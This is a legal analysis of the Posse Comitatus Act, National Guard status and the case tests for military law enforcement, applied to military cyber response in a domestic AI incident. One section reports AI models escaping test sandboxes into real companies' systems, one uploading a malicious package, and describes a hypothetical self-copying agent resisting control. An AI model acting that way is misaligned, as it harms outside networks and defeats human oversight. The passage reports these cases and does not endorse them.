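# Posse Comitatus and Insurrection Act limits on the US military in domestic AI incidents

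## What is the Posse Comitatus Act, and whom does it bind?

The Posse Comitatus Act is an American statute of 1878 that makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce civilian law inside the country unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. It is the main legal reason soldiers in the United States do not ordinarily arrest civilians, search their homes or investigate their crimes. As Joseph Nunn explains in *Limiting the Military’s Role in Law Enforcement* (2024), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, the Latin phrase means "the power of the county". It referred to the people a sheriff could summon to help suppress lawlessness, like the posse in a Western film.

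Most disputes about the Act have concerned riots, drug smuggling and the Mexican border, but it could also matter in an "AI incident". In this report, that term means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm across many computer networks, through an attack, misuse, a malfunction or its own unintended conduct. Officials might then want military cyber units to step in, and the Act, which Congress wrote with infantry and polling stations in mind, would apply to those units.

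### One sentence of criminal law

The Act is a single sentence, section 1385 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The current text applies to anyone who "willfully uses any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". Violators face a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The Act exempts cases "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress".

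The word "willfully" narrows the crime a good deal. In 1878, the Senate's draft punished only "willful and knowing" violations, while the House's draft had no such limit. The negotiators kept "willfully", but nobody in the debate explained what it meant. Jennifer Elsea, a legislative attorney, concludes in the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (updated in 2018) that a court would probably not convict someone who had not deliberately disregarded the law. So an officer who misjudged a confusing emergency in good faith would probably not be guilty of a crime, though the officer's order might still be unlawful.

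The word "expressly" came out of a similar bargain. The House wanted no constitutional exception, while the Senate wanted one for anything the Constitution authorized, expressly or otherwise. The compromise kept the exception but limited it to what the Constitution expressly authorized, and the bill's managers in each house told their colleagues that their own side had prevailed. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* concludes from this wording that the constitutional exception is empty, since no clause of the Constitution expressly lets the president use the military to execute the law. The executive branch, however, has long claimed that some exceptions exist by implication.

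The Act does not define "execute the laws". The Congressional Research Service points out that, read literally, the phrase might cover soldiers delivering the mail. In practice it means conduct such as arrests, searches, seizures and criminal investigation of civilians, and the courts have developed tests for less clear cases. The military may usually give "indirect assistance", such as equipment, training or advice that leaves the enforcement itself to civilians.

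### From Reconstruction to the Space Force

Before 1878, federal marshals could call on soldiers for help, much as sheriffs called on civilians. Congress had given marshals the power to summon a posse, and officials understood that to include troops. Attorney General Caleb Cushing made this understanding official doctrine in 1854, in an opinion on whether the government had to reimburse a marshal in Chicago who had paid police and militiamen to help hold a fugitive slave. Cushing wrote that everyone in the district over the age of fifteen belonged to the posse, including soldiers serving in organized units under their own officers. Two years later, the government relied on this opinion to use federal troops in the fighting over slavery in Kansas.

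After the Civil War, federal troops in the defeated South protected Black voters and the Republican state governments those voters helped elect. In 1877 the Democratic majority in the House attached a ban on using troops this way to the bill that funded the Army. The Republican Senate rejected the ban, and the session ended without an Army appropriation. The House tried again the next year with a posse comitatus section, which the Senate accepted with minor changes, and it became law on 18 June 1878.

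In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Posse comitatus*, Charles Kels, an Air Force reserve lawyer, argues that the Act came out of white Southern resentment at the protection of Black political rights, and that its sponsors wanted to make sure Reconstruction could not return. He rejects as a myth the common view that the Act expresses an old American distrust of standing armies. The Act's timing and sponsors support his account of the history. Nunn agrees about the motive but thinks the law still protects a sound principle, that military policing should be exceptional and under civilian control. They differ mainly over how much weight the Act deserves today. Kels would base the case against military policing on older constitutional traditions, while Nunn would strengthen the statute.

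In 1878, the Act ended the marshals' power to call out troops on their own. It did little to limit the president's power, as the military jurist William Winthrop observed at the time, because the president could still use the Insurrection Act, the statutes that allow troops to suppress insurrection or enforce the law in stated conditions. The decision to use troops therefore moved to higher officials. An FBI field office today cannot borrow an Army unit to carry out a search unless a statute permits it, and under the most important of those statutes, the decision belongs to the president.

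The 1878 text covered only the Army. An early draft would have covered "any part of the land or naval forces", and some commentators believe that the sponsors dropped the Navy because a naval clause in an Army funding bill invited a procedural objection. In 1956 Congress moved the provision into Title 18 and added the Air Force. Courts generally held that the Act did not itself bind the Navy or the Marine Corps, but the Defense Department applied the same limits to them as a matter of policy. In December 2021 Congress added both services and the Space Force to the Act.

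That amendment matters for computer emergencies. Cyber Command, which defends military networks and conducts military operations in cyberspace, draws its people from several services. Before 2021 a Navy or Marine team that strayed into police work would have broken regulations. Whoever sent it there today could be committing a federal crime. (Accounts written before the amendment, including the Congressional Research Service's study and Kels's essay, describe the narrower Act.)

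### The working rules

The Posse Comitatus Act is a single sentence of criminal law that gives commanders little guidance. Congress added more in 1981 with what is now 10 U.S.C. 275, *Restriction on direct participation by military personnel*. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write regulations ensuring that no activity under its chapter, which covers military support for civilian police, includes "direct participation" by service members in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity" unless another law authorizes it. The section does not itself forbid soldiers to do anything. A 1989 amendment widened the rule from support given to civilian police to "any activity" under the chapter. Section 275 still omits the Space Force from its list of services, probably because of a drafting oversight. The omission may have little practical effect, since the Act itself now covers the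 Space Force.

The regulations are in Instruction 3025.21, the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013), which the department revised in 2019. Unless an exception applies, military personnel helping civilian police may not:

- stop a vehicle, vessel or aircraft;
- carry out a search or a seizure;
- arrest people, stop and frisk them, or question witnesses and suspects;
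- use or threaten force, except in self-defence or in defence of certain others;
- collect evidence, provide security, control crowds or traffic, or staff checkpoints;
- follow or watch people, vehicles, items, transactions or places, or work as undercover agents or informants;
- run forensic tests on evidence from a suspect for a civilian investigation, unless the case has a military connection or the requesting official certifies in writing that the evidence came by consent.

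Nothing on this list refers to networks, servers or software, but several items fit computer work fairly easily. A technician who copies a suspect's disk so that the FBI can build a case is collecting evidence, and one who then analyses the copy is doing forensics. Watching traffic on a company's network looks a lot like surveillance of "transactions", although whoever wrote that word may have meant drug deals.

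The Instruction also allows personnel to take part directly in law enforcement when the president has invoked the Insurrection Act, when another statute expressly permits it, or when the action's main purpose is military. A commander may also act temporarily to quell a large, unexpected civil disturbance if nobody can reach the president in time and the local authorities have lost control. Outside such emergencies, a civilian agency generally needs the Secretary of Defense's approval for direct help, and the department must refuse any request that could harm military readiness.

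The 2019 text is out of date in one respect. It treats the Navy and the Marine Corps as covered "by policy" and lets the Secretary authorize exceptions for them in advance, case by case. Since 2021 the criminal statute has covered both services directly, and a cabinet secretary cannot waive a criminal statute by memorandum. The Secretary's power to grant exceptions should therefore have little effect now unless an Act of Congress authorizes the exception.

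### Who is covered

Whether the Act applies to a service member depends mainly on who commands that person and under which body of law. The National Guard is the hard case because it can serve in three ways. It is the modern form of the state militias and has 54 separate organizations, most of whose members hold civilian jobs. On *state active duty*, a governor commands the troops and the state pays them. In *Title 32 status*, the governor still commands them, but the federal government pays. In *Title 10 status*, the president has "federalized" the troops, which means placing them in federal service under presidential command.

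| Force | Who commands it | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force | President | Yes |
| National Guard, Title 10 status | President | Yes |
| National Guard, Title 32 status | Governor, with federal pay | Generally held not to; Nunn argues that it should for missions the president requests |
| National Guard, state active duty | Governor, at state expense | No; state law and the Constitution still apply |
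| District of Columbia Guard | President, at all times | Justice Department: not in "militia" status. Nunn calls that a legal fiction |
| Coast Guard | Homeland Security; the Navy in wartime or on the president's order | No; Congress has given it police powers |
| Civilian employees of military agencies | Civilian or military superiors | Disputed: most courts say yes, the Justice Department says no |

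Case law firmly supports the rule that the Act binds National Guard members only when they are in federal service. The federal district court in Washington restated in its *National Guard Ruling* (2025) that a federalized Guard is subject to the Act. The men whose pay prompted Cushing's opinion included state militia, which could suggest that Congress meant to cover the militia whoever commanded it. The Congressional Research Service sets out this argument but reports that the courts have held otherwise.

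The rule looks weakest when the Guard is in Title 32 status. Congress created that status in the 1950s so that the federal government could pay for the Guard's training. A 2006 amendment added operations "at the request of the President or Secretary of Defense", which the Justice Department reads as covering practically any mission, including police work. Nunn objects that Congress mainly had homeland defence and natural disasters in mind. He concedes that governors may refuse a request, and that state command is a real argument for leaving these missions outside the Act. But a president needs only one willing governor out of 53. In June 2020, President Trump asked 15 states to send troops to Washington during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Eleven governors agreed, although the city's mayor had not consented.

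Civilian employees matter more in a cyber emergency than in a riot because they do much of the technical work in military agencies. Most courts have treated them as "part" of the armed forces, often without discussing the point. The Justice Department disagrees and holds that the military may assign them to work with law enforcement. The opening paragraphs of the Department of Defense Instruction extend it to civilian employees and to contractors' work, and the Congressional Research Service cites that passage as though it settled the matter. But a later section lifts the restrictions on direct assistance for civilian employees unless a military officer directly controls them. An agency that followed the Instruction could therefore assign a civilian analyst a task that it could not assign a sergeant, though a court might not accept the distinction.

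### The District of Columbia Guard

The District of Columbia's National Guard has answered to the president since 1802, when it existed mainly to protect the federal government. Every other Guard answers to a governor until the president federalizes it. The president now directs the District's Guard through the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force, and the mayor has to request its help in an emergency.

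The Justice Department holds that the Act does not always apply to the District's Guard, even though the president always commands it. In 1989 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the Act did not prohibit the Guard from supporting the city police in drug cases while "in its militia status (i.e., not in federal service)". The Knight Institute's *Use of the National Guard to Support Drug Interdiction Efforts* reproduces the opinion.

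The department's position has formal support, because courts have made the Act's application to the Guard depend on whether it is in federal service, and the District's Guard, like other militias, can be in or out of federal service. Nunn replies that the distinction is meaningless for the District's Guard, since the president commands it and the federal government pays for it either way. The department's reading lets a president use troops as police without relying on an exception to the Act, which is what the Act was supposed to prevent. Nunn has the stronger argument about the Act's purpose, but the department's position is at least arguable from the words "any part of the Army", and no court had ruled on it when Nunn wrote in 2024.

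In a lawsuit over the deployment that began in Washington in August 2025, the District argued in its *Combined memorandum in opposition to defendants motion to dismiss* (2025) that the government had violated both the Act and section 275. The district court granted preliminary relief on a different ground, the lack of legal authority for the deployment. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit (2025) put that relief on hold and noted that neither court had reached the Posse Comitatus question. Appeals judges were still questioning the government about the deployment in mid-October 2026, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Even a final decision may not address the 1989 theory, because the district court's opinion, as FindLaw reproduces it, describes all the units involved, including the District's own, as being in Title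 32 status.

### Why AI raises the question

In 2026 AI models broke into the computer systems of real organizations during tests that were supposed to be contained. The developer Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini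 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

These failures happened in tests and fell far short of a national emergency, but planners have begun to think about worse cases. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes containing a runaway system by cutting off what it needs to operate, beginning with data centres and networks. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are built in advance and easy to reset. For a system that is actively resisting control, he recommends escalating steps, including shutting down networks and denying the system compute (the chips, servers and data centres on which AI runs). He thinks preparing for those steps requires national-security-level authorization. Private firms own most of these networks and hardware, while much of the government's skill in cyber operations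 is in the military, and that mismatch would lead officials to turn to Cyber Command.

A hypothetical case, "the example incident", will make the rules easier to test. An AI agent running on rented servers in a Virginia data centre copies itself to servers in Ohio and into the networks of 40 companies, including hospitals. For 72 hours, nobody knows whether the cause is a foreign attack, a crime or a malfunction. During that time, officials ask the military to defend the 40 networks, collect data from them so investigators can trace the agent, and take control of the servers in Virginia and Ohio.

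Whether the Act applies depends largely on who receives the request. Virginia's governor could send a Guard cyber team to the data centre on state active duty, and the Act would not apply, though the team would still need authority under state law and would have to respect the constitutional limits on searches. The governor of Ohio could do the same there. If the president then federalized both teams to put them under a single command, the Act would apply to them. It would apply to a regular Cyber Command team from the start, and the team's lawyers would have to ask whether each of the three tasks amounts to executing the laws.

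## Which military activities count as executing the law?

Courts use three tests to decide whether a military activity counts as executing the laws:

- Under the compulsion test, the military may not exercise "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power. Roughly, soldiers may not direct civilians, forbid them things or force them.
- Under the direct-involvement test, soldiers may not take a direct, active part in enforcing the law.
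- Under the pervasion test, military involvement may not "pervade the activities of civilian authorities".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) lists all three, using wording from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In that circuit, failing any one of them violates the Posse Comitatus Act.

The compulsion test depends on what happened to the civilian, the direct-involvement test on what the soldier did, and the pervasion test on how much of the police operation became military. The same facts can therefore pass one test and fail another, as happened in the cases that produced the tests.

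### Wounded Knee

In February 1973, members and supporters of the American Indian Movement, a Native American protest group, occupied the village of Wounded Knee on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota. FBI agents and federal marshals surrounded it for 71 days. President Nixon did not invoke the Insurrection Act, but the Pentagon sent Colonel Volney Warner, chief of staff of the 82nd Airborne Division, to report on whether the government would need troops. Warner also advised the civilian officials on tactics and urged them to have their agents shoot to wound rather than kill. The Army lent armoured personnel carriers, weapons and ammunition. National Guard mechanics maintained vehicles, and military aircraft photographed the area.

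Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing law enforcement officers during a civil disorder. That offence protects only officers who are "lawfully engaged" in their duties, so defendants argued that the Army's help had made the whole operation unlawful. Three trial judges considered this argument on much the same facts, and each came up with a different test.

In *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974), Judge Warren Urbom considered whether the use of soldiers had pervaded the work of the FBI and the marshals. The soldiers' advice and assistance troubled him much more than the borrowed equipment. The prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officers were acting lawfully, and Urbom acquitted because he had a reasonable doubt on that point.

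In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), the government asked Judge Andrew Bogue before trial to keep evidence of the Army's role from the jury. Bogue read the Act as forbidding only the direct, active use of troops. His list of active uses covered arrests, searches, seizing evidence, investigating crimes, interviewing witnesses and chasing escaped prisoners. His list of passive uses covered reporting on whether troops were needed, making contingency plans, advising on tactics, delivering and maintaining equipment, training police to use it and flying photographic reconnaissance. Bogue wrote the lists for a case about Wounded Knee, so it is unsurprising that nearly everything the Army was known to have done there is on the passive one. The lists have nonetheless lasted, and both the 1981 statute on "direct participation" and the Defense Department's list of forbidden acts closely resemble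 the active one.

Judge Bruce Van Sickle took a third approach in *United States v. McArthur* (1975). He thought Congress had feared military power over citizens, so he asked whether the Army had subjected anyone to its rules, prohibitions or force. Warner could recommend a policy on shooting, but he did not command the agents who carried it out. Van Sickle convicted the defendants, and the Eighth Circuit appeals court affirmed in *United States v. Casper* (1976), based on his opinion.

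Part of the disagreement was procedural. Urbom needed only a reasonable doubt to acquit, while Bogue was interpreting the statute before a jury had heard any evidence. But the judges also disagreed about whether a colonel helps to enforce the law when an FBI commander follows the colonel's advice. Urbom thought enough influence of that kind could taint the operation. Bogue classed advice as passive however persuasive it was, and Van Sickle considered only whether the military exercised its authority over citizens.

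A later civil case showed how much the result could depend on the facts, even under the same test. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), people who had been in Wounded Knee sued military and civilian officials for damages, including Alexander Haig, the Army's vice chief of staff during the siege. They alleged that the defendants had unlawfully used the military to confine them with roadblocks and armed patrols. The Eighth Circuit applied Van Sickle's compulsion test but narrowed it a little, requiring that the military actually regulate, forbid or compel some conduct by the plaintiffs. A mere threat of future harm was not enough. The court held that the alleged confinement would count as executing the law if the plaintiffs could prove it. The siege had looked lawful in *McArthur*, where the judge had a trial record, but potentially unlawful in *Bissonette*, where the court had to assume that the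 complaint was true.

The Supreme Court affirmed *Bissonette* in 1988 only because it lacked a quorum to hear the case, and it has never chosen among the tests.

### From passive to active help

The later cases mostly concern drugs, and courts usually rule for the military. The table is ordered from the most passive kind of help to the most active.

| Case | What the military did | Did it break the Act? |
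|---|---|---|
| *Hartley* (Fifth Circuit, 1986) | The Air Force told civilian authorities about unidentified aircraft | No |
| *Yunis* (D.C. Circuit, 1991) | The Navy housed and transported a suspect in FBI custody | No |
| *Kahn* (Ninth Circuit, 1994; also spelled *Khan*) | The Navy provided ships and backup support | No |
| *Bacon* (Eleventh Circuit, 1988) | One Army officer took part in a civilian drug investigation | No |
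| *Dreyer* (Ninth Circuit, 2015) | A Navy investigator searched for people sharing child pornography, and the results supported a search warrant | Yes |

*Hartley* is the easy case because the Air Force passed on information and civilians decided what to do about it. *Yunis* is less clear-cut. FBI agents lured a hijacking suspect onto a yacht in the Mediterranean and arrested him, and the Navy then carried him on a warship while the agents questioned him. Confinement on a warship is highly coercive, but the D.C. Circuit called the Navy's role passive and found no exercise of compulsory military power. The best explanation is that the FBI had arrested the man and kept custody of him, so he was under civilian authority even while held on a Navy ship.

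*Bacon* does not fit Bogue's lists well. An Army officer who takes part in a civilian drug case is investigating a crime, which Bogue would have called active. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction because one officer's participation did not pervade the civilian operation, so the choice of test probably decided the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats the three tests as ways of asking whether the military executed the law or actively helped to, or helped so indirectly that the Act does not apply. That approach works for *Hartley* but does not explain how to treat a single soldier who does real detective work.

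### The Los Angeles ruling

*Newsom v. Trump* involved far more military activity than that of one officer or one ship. In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump ordered National Guard troops into federal service. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called up 4,000 members of the California Guard without Governor Gavin Newsom's consent and sent about 700 Marines, who served with the Guard troops as Task Force 51. The president relied on section 12406, which concerns calling up the Guard, and did not invoke the Insurrection Act.

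California sued. Judge Charles Breyer initially found too little evidence of a Posse Comitatus violation to block the deployment on that ground. He held a trial without a jury from 11 to 13 August and ruled on 2 September that the government had broken the Act.

Much of the evidence came from the military. William Harrington, deputy chief of staff for Task Force 51, testified that he told an Army briefing on the first day that federalized Guard members would lose the ability to do law enforcement. Everyone present agreed. The troops' later training on the Act included a slide listing twelve forbidden law enforcement functions, but instructors told them orally that four were allowed: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. That instruction came from the top of the Defense Department. Its stated basis was a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property,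 personnel and functions, a version of the president's claimed protective power.

The resulting orders were confusing. Troops learned that they could not block public roads or impede traffic, because those were police functions, but that they could control traffic to protect federal agents. Hegseth put the exception in writing only on 23 June, about two weeks into the deployment. His memorandum allowed perimeters, crowd control, temporary detention and "cursory" searches. Because it covered the protection of federal personnel as well as buildings, troops could use these powers wherever federal agents went. At trial, the government maintained that it could send troops without an actual threat.

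On 10 June, an Army representative emailed federal agencies about how to word their requests for troops. The agencies were to replace "security" with "protection", and "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report". If they could not convert an activity into a "protection" term, the troops could not do it. Nobody explained to the agencies what "protection" meant or which functions were lawful. Changing the word does not change what a soldier does on arrival, and the requests that followed included "force protection" for agents carrying out search warrants. The email may still have had an innocent purpose, since lawyers often insist on precise wording, and a request to guard a building is different from a request to police a neighbourhood.

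Task Force 51 answered 64 requests. Breyer's findings describe a wide range of work:

- Until mid-July, troops went along on about 75 per cent of immigration enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles.
- On 12 June, a Marine guarding a federal building put a veteran in flexible handcuffs and held him for about 25 minutes until federal officers took over. The Marine did not question him.
- On 13 June, troops and military vehicles helped cordon off a boulevard in Long Beach while drug enforcement and FBI agents went to a house to look for someone who had thrown rocks at a protest.
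- On 18 June, more than 300 troops set up a perimeter around a drug raid on a marijuana farm in Mecca, over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles. There were only about 200 agents, and nobody had identified a specific threat.
- On 7 July, about 80 troops supported a march by federal agents through MacArthur Park, which the planning slides described as a "show of presence". The troops staffed two traffic control points. They met no resistance.
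- On 10 July, troops helped block a road near a cannabis farm in Carpinteria and physically turned away a woman with a megaphone.
- The same day in Camarillo, agents called for troops after a crowd threw rocks and damaged vehicles.

Some of these incidents are stronger evidence of law enforcement than others. Camarillo is probably the government's best example, because agents were under attack when they asked for help. Carpinteria is one of its worst, because soldiers did a police job at the traffic points and at least one civilian had to obey them. The agency wanted soldiers there because using its own agents would have slowed the raid. In Long Beach, the evidence did not establish whether the cordon had stopped anybody from using the road, which would matter under *Bissonette*.

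Breyer concluded that the government had executed the laws by systematically using armed soldiers and military vehicles to set up perimeters and traffic blockades, control crowds and display a military presence. He also found that it had acted willfully. He rejected both the protective exception and the argument that section 12406 authorized the troops to enforce the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*, he traced the violations to a directive from top leadership. The decision concerned policy more than individual soldiers' acts, and the troops reported no violations of their rules.

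To sue in federal court, California needed "standing", meaning a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. The judge accepted one of the state's three theories of injury, that unlawful military policing intruded on its powers, because the Constitution leaves policing mainly to the states. He rejected the state's costs as a basis for standing because its largest expenses fell on 9 to 11 June, before the first alleged violation on 12 June. He also found the state's claims of "tensions" and "fear" among residents too vague.

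The injunction covered Guard members then deployed in California and any other troops already sent there. It barred the government from using them to execute the laws and gave eleven examples, which States United's *National Guard Deployment Litigation* quotes. Seven are ordinary police work, such as arresting and searching people, gathering evidence, questioning suspects and serving as informants. The other four are the functions that instructors had told the troops were allowed. The government could resume any of the eleven only under a valid constitutional or statutory exception.

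### The appeal

The injunction never took effect. Breyer had delayed it until 12 September, and on 4 September the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering the government's appeal, No. 25-5553. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court put that appeal on hold on 12 January 2026 until it had resolved two others. California had asked for the hold, and the government did not oppose it.

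The Ninth Circuit decided one of the related appeals on 23 October 2026. According to Somin (2026), *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, the court held that the president had probably lacked authority to federalize the Guard. The panel was split, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. That ruling concerns when a president may call up the Guard and leaves open what the troops may do once they arrive. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on No. 25-5553 by early December 2026. Breyer's opinion therefore shows in detail how one judge applied the Act after a trial, but the government does not currently have to obey it.

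On appeal, the Justice Department's *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025) defines executing the laws narrowly, as traditional police work: investigating crimes, making arrests, deciding whom to prosecute, and obtaining and carrying out warrants. It argues that the troops in Los Angeles did none of this, but stood guard while civilian agents did. The brief cites *Khan* and a similar Ninth Circuit decision, *United States v. Klimavicius-Viloria* (1998), and contends that Breyer had no authority for treating a protective perimeter as law enforcement.

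Shumate and colleagues also criticize his use of the military's own training, arguing that what an officer or instructor believed about the Act is irrelevant to what it means. They add that a willful violation requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful, and that California did not prove such knowledge. Their other arguments concern whether a state may use a criminal statute to get an injunction, and whether section 12406 supplies the "express" authority the Act requires. They also say the injunction is so broad that it effectively bans any protection of federal staff at work.

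They are right that the training slides should not determine the legal definition. An army may, out of caution, forbid its soldiers more than the law does, and a judge should not read those extra limits into the statute. The slides are better evidence of what officials knew, which bears on willfulness. But that evidence is mixed, because the department's leaders had also told commanders that an exception applied.

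The argument about perimeters is weaker. *Khan* and *Klimavicius-Viloria* involved drug smuggling at sea, where the Navy was backing up a boarding party and there was no public street to close. A soldier who turns people back from a road in Carpinteria is controlling civilians directly, and *Bissonette* treated military roadblocks as a possible violation of the Act. The brief's claim that nobody did traditional police work is also hard to reconcile with the handcuffing of the veteran, whatever the Marine's reason for stopping him. But soldiers who stood near immigration agents without stopping or directing anyone look much more like the backup in *Khan*. An appeals court could reasonably uphold Breyer on the roadblocks and reverse him on the rest.

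Eleven days after the government filed its brief, the Supreme Court issued an interim order in *Trump v. Illinois*, a case about troops in Chicago, that raised a separate difficulty. The executive branch has long maintained that guarding federal staff and buildings is not executing the laws under the Posse Comitatus Act. But the president had called up the Guard under a provision for cases in which he cannot "execute the laws" with the regular forces. The Court reasoned that if guarding does not count as executing the laws under the Posse Comitatus Act, it is hard to see how it could count under the call-up provision.

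### What carries over to computers

Apart from *Dreyer*, these cases involve roads, ships, aircraft and people. Judges would have to apply them to networks by analogy, and some analogies are closer than others.

The compulsion test applies fairly well to AI incidents. In the example incident, a military team that sends the hospitals a technical description of the AI agent compels no one, and its position resembles the Air Force's in *Hartley*. A team that blocks traffic between a company and the internet, or locks customers out of a rented server, is doing something closer to closing a road. The agent has no rights for the military to infringe, so the test concerns the people whose machines it is running on and anyone else who depends on those machines. A company that invited the team in and can tell it to leave is in a different position from one that received an order, though its customers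 may have had no say.

Investigation is harder to separate from repair. To stop the agent from spreading, engineers would want to check logs for how it entered each network and where it went next. They might also learn from those logs who rented the Virginia servers and launched it. For the first 72 hours nobody knows whether anyone committed a crime, so a technician could start by fixing a hospital's network and end up gathering evidence against a civilian with the same tools. A court would probably consider when the team started looking for a person and who asked it to.

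The Wounded Knee judges never settled whether military advice counts as executing the law. An FBI commander could understand and reject Warner's recommendation about shooting. But an FBI supervisor may have no practical way to disagree with a Cyber Command engineer who says that 300 servers must go offline within ten minutes. The supervisor still makes the formal decision, and under *Red Feather* that would probably be enough, but a judge who followed *Jaramillo* might find that the military had taken over the operation.

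The number of military personnel would be a poor guide to whether they had pervaded a civilian investigation. One officer did not do so in *Bacon*, but six people with automated tools could do most of the technical work on 40 company networks. The wording used to describe the work would not help much either. In Los Angeles, the Army replaced "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report", which also describes what network defenders ordinarily do. A judge would have to find out what the team monitored and who received its reports.

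The Los Angeles appeal bears most directly on operations that combine civilian law enforcement and the military. Suppose FBI agents enter the Virginia data centre with a warrant while a military team cuts the building's outside connections, so that the AI agent cannot copy itself elsewhere during the search. Under Breyer's reasoning, that team would resemble the soldiers who closed the road in Carpinteria. On the Justice Department's account, only the FBI would be executing the law, while the military held the perimeter.

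## When is a military response defence and not law enforcement?

The executive branch has long claimed that some domestic military operations fall outside the Posse Comitatus Act, even when the troops do things that police also do. It relies on three grounds:

- Under the military purpose doctrine, an act done mainly for a military purpose is not law enforcement merely because it also helps civilian authorities.
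- Under the protective power, the president may use troops to protect federal property, personnel and functions.
- Under emergency authority, a local commander may restore order when nobody can reach the president in time.

None of these appears in the text of the Act. They are awkward to apply in an AI incident because they all depend on what the troops are responding to, and officials may have to act before they know what that is.

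### The military purpose doctrine

The Defense Department's rules exempt actions taken "for the primary purpose of furthering a DoD or foreign affairs function", even if civilian authorities get "incidental benefits" from them. The exemption does not cover actions meant mainly to help civilian police, or any "subterfuge" to get around the Posse Comitatus Act. This wording comes from the *Code of Federal Regulations*, but the department removed it in April 2018 because Instruction 3025.21, which remains in force, already contained the same guidance.

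Most uses of the doctrine are uncontroversial. The military has to enforce its own criminal code, keep order on its bases, and protect its secrets, staff and equipment, and nobody seriously thinks Congress meant to prevent that in 1878. But the broad wording is fairly new. The law professor Chris Mirasola, in *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump v. United States*, traces it to a 1989 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which reversed the office's own 1986 opinion. The office gave no reasons beyond citing regulations that the Defense Department itself had written in 1982. Army regulations from 1972 contain nothing so broad.

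A better defence of the doctrine starts from the statute's words "execute the laws". A pilot who shoots down an enemy bomber over Virginia is not executing any law against the crew, even if its members have broken several. On this view the doctrine follows from the statute's wording and needs no separate exception.

The rule is hard to apply when an operation has both military and law enforcement purposes. The rule provides no way to rank them, or to decide whether the purpose that counts is the president's, the commander's or the technician's. In *Dreyer*, the Navy had a legitimate interest in finding sailors who shared child pornography, but that interest could not justify its investigator's search for anyone in Washington State who was doing so. The government can also create a military purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration set up "national defense areas" along the Mexican border,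 which made keeping people off that land a matter of base security. Mirasola notes that the administration used the doctrine to justify temporary searches and detention there.

Repelling a foreign attack is the clearest case of defence. A few weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, John Yoo and Robert Delahunty of the Justice Department wrote in a memorandum that using military force against terrorists inside the country would protect national security rather than execute the laws. They predicted that courts would defer to the executive's stated purpose. A 2002 memorandum used the same reasoning to support the military detention of suspected terrorists in the United States. In October 2008 Steven Bradbury, also of the Justice Department, warned officials against relying on the 2001 memorandum. According to Mirasola, Bradbury rejected that sweeping use of the doctrine but not the doctrine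 itself.

Even Mirasola, a critic of the executive's lawyers, accepts that the armed forces have a proper domestic role in protecting the country from invasion. It is unsettled what else counts as an "attack". A foreign army's hackers disabling hospitals would probably qualify. A foreign ransomware gang looks much more like a criminal enterprise, although Congress has separately given the military some powers over foreign cyber operations.

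### The protective power

The executive branch's lawyers base the protective power mainly on the Constitution's Take Care Clause, which requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". They rely on two Supreme Court cases from the 1890s.

*In re Neagle* (1890) concerned a deputy marshal who, while guarding Justice Stephen Field in California, killed a man who attacked the justice. The Court held that the state could not prosecute the marshal, because he had been doing his federal duty. In passing, it treated the president's authority to protect the mail with a guard of soldiers or marshals as beyond doubt. *In re Debs* (1895) arose from a railway strike that President Cleveland sent troops to help break. The Court upheld an injunction against the strikers and remarked that in an emergency "the army of the Nation, and all its militia" could compel obedience to the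 law.

William Rehnquist, later chief justice, relied on both cases in a 1971 Justice Department opinion. Antiwar protesters were planning to block the roads into Washington to keep federal employees from getting to work. Rehnquist concluded that the president had inherent authority to use troops to protect federal property and functions, and that using them this way would not be law enforcement.

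The Defense Department's June 2025 memorandum for Los Angeles took this idea much further. It allowed crowd control "reasonably necessary to ensure the execution of Federal functions", which can take place almost anywhere, not just at a particular building.

Judge Breyer gave several reasons for rejecting the protective power as an exception to the Act:

- An inherent power is by definition not one that the Constitution "expressly" grants.
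- Congress had already legislated on the subject, and the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills prevents a president from overriding Congress in that situation.
- *Neagle* was about a marshal, and its one sentence about soldiers was a hypothetical in a 75-page decision that never mentioned the Act.
- *Debs* was about the powers of the federal government as a whole, and the Court did not rule on Cleveland's use of troops.
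- The exception would have no limit, since troops could accompany any federal employee with a risky job, including tax agents and workplace safety inspectors.

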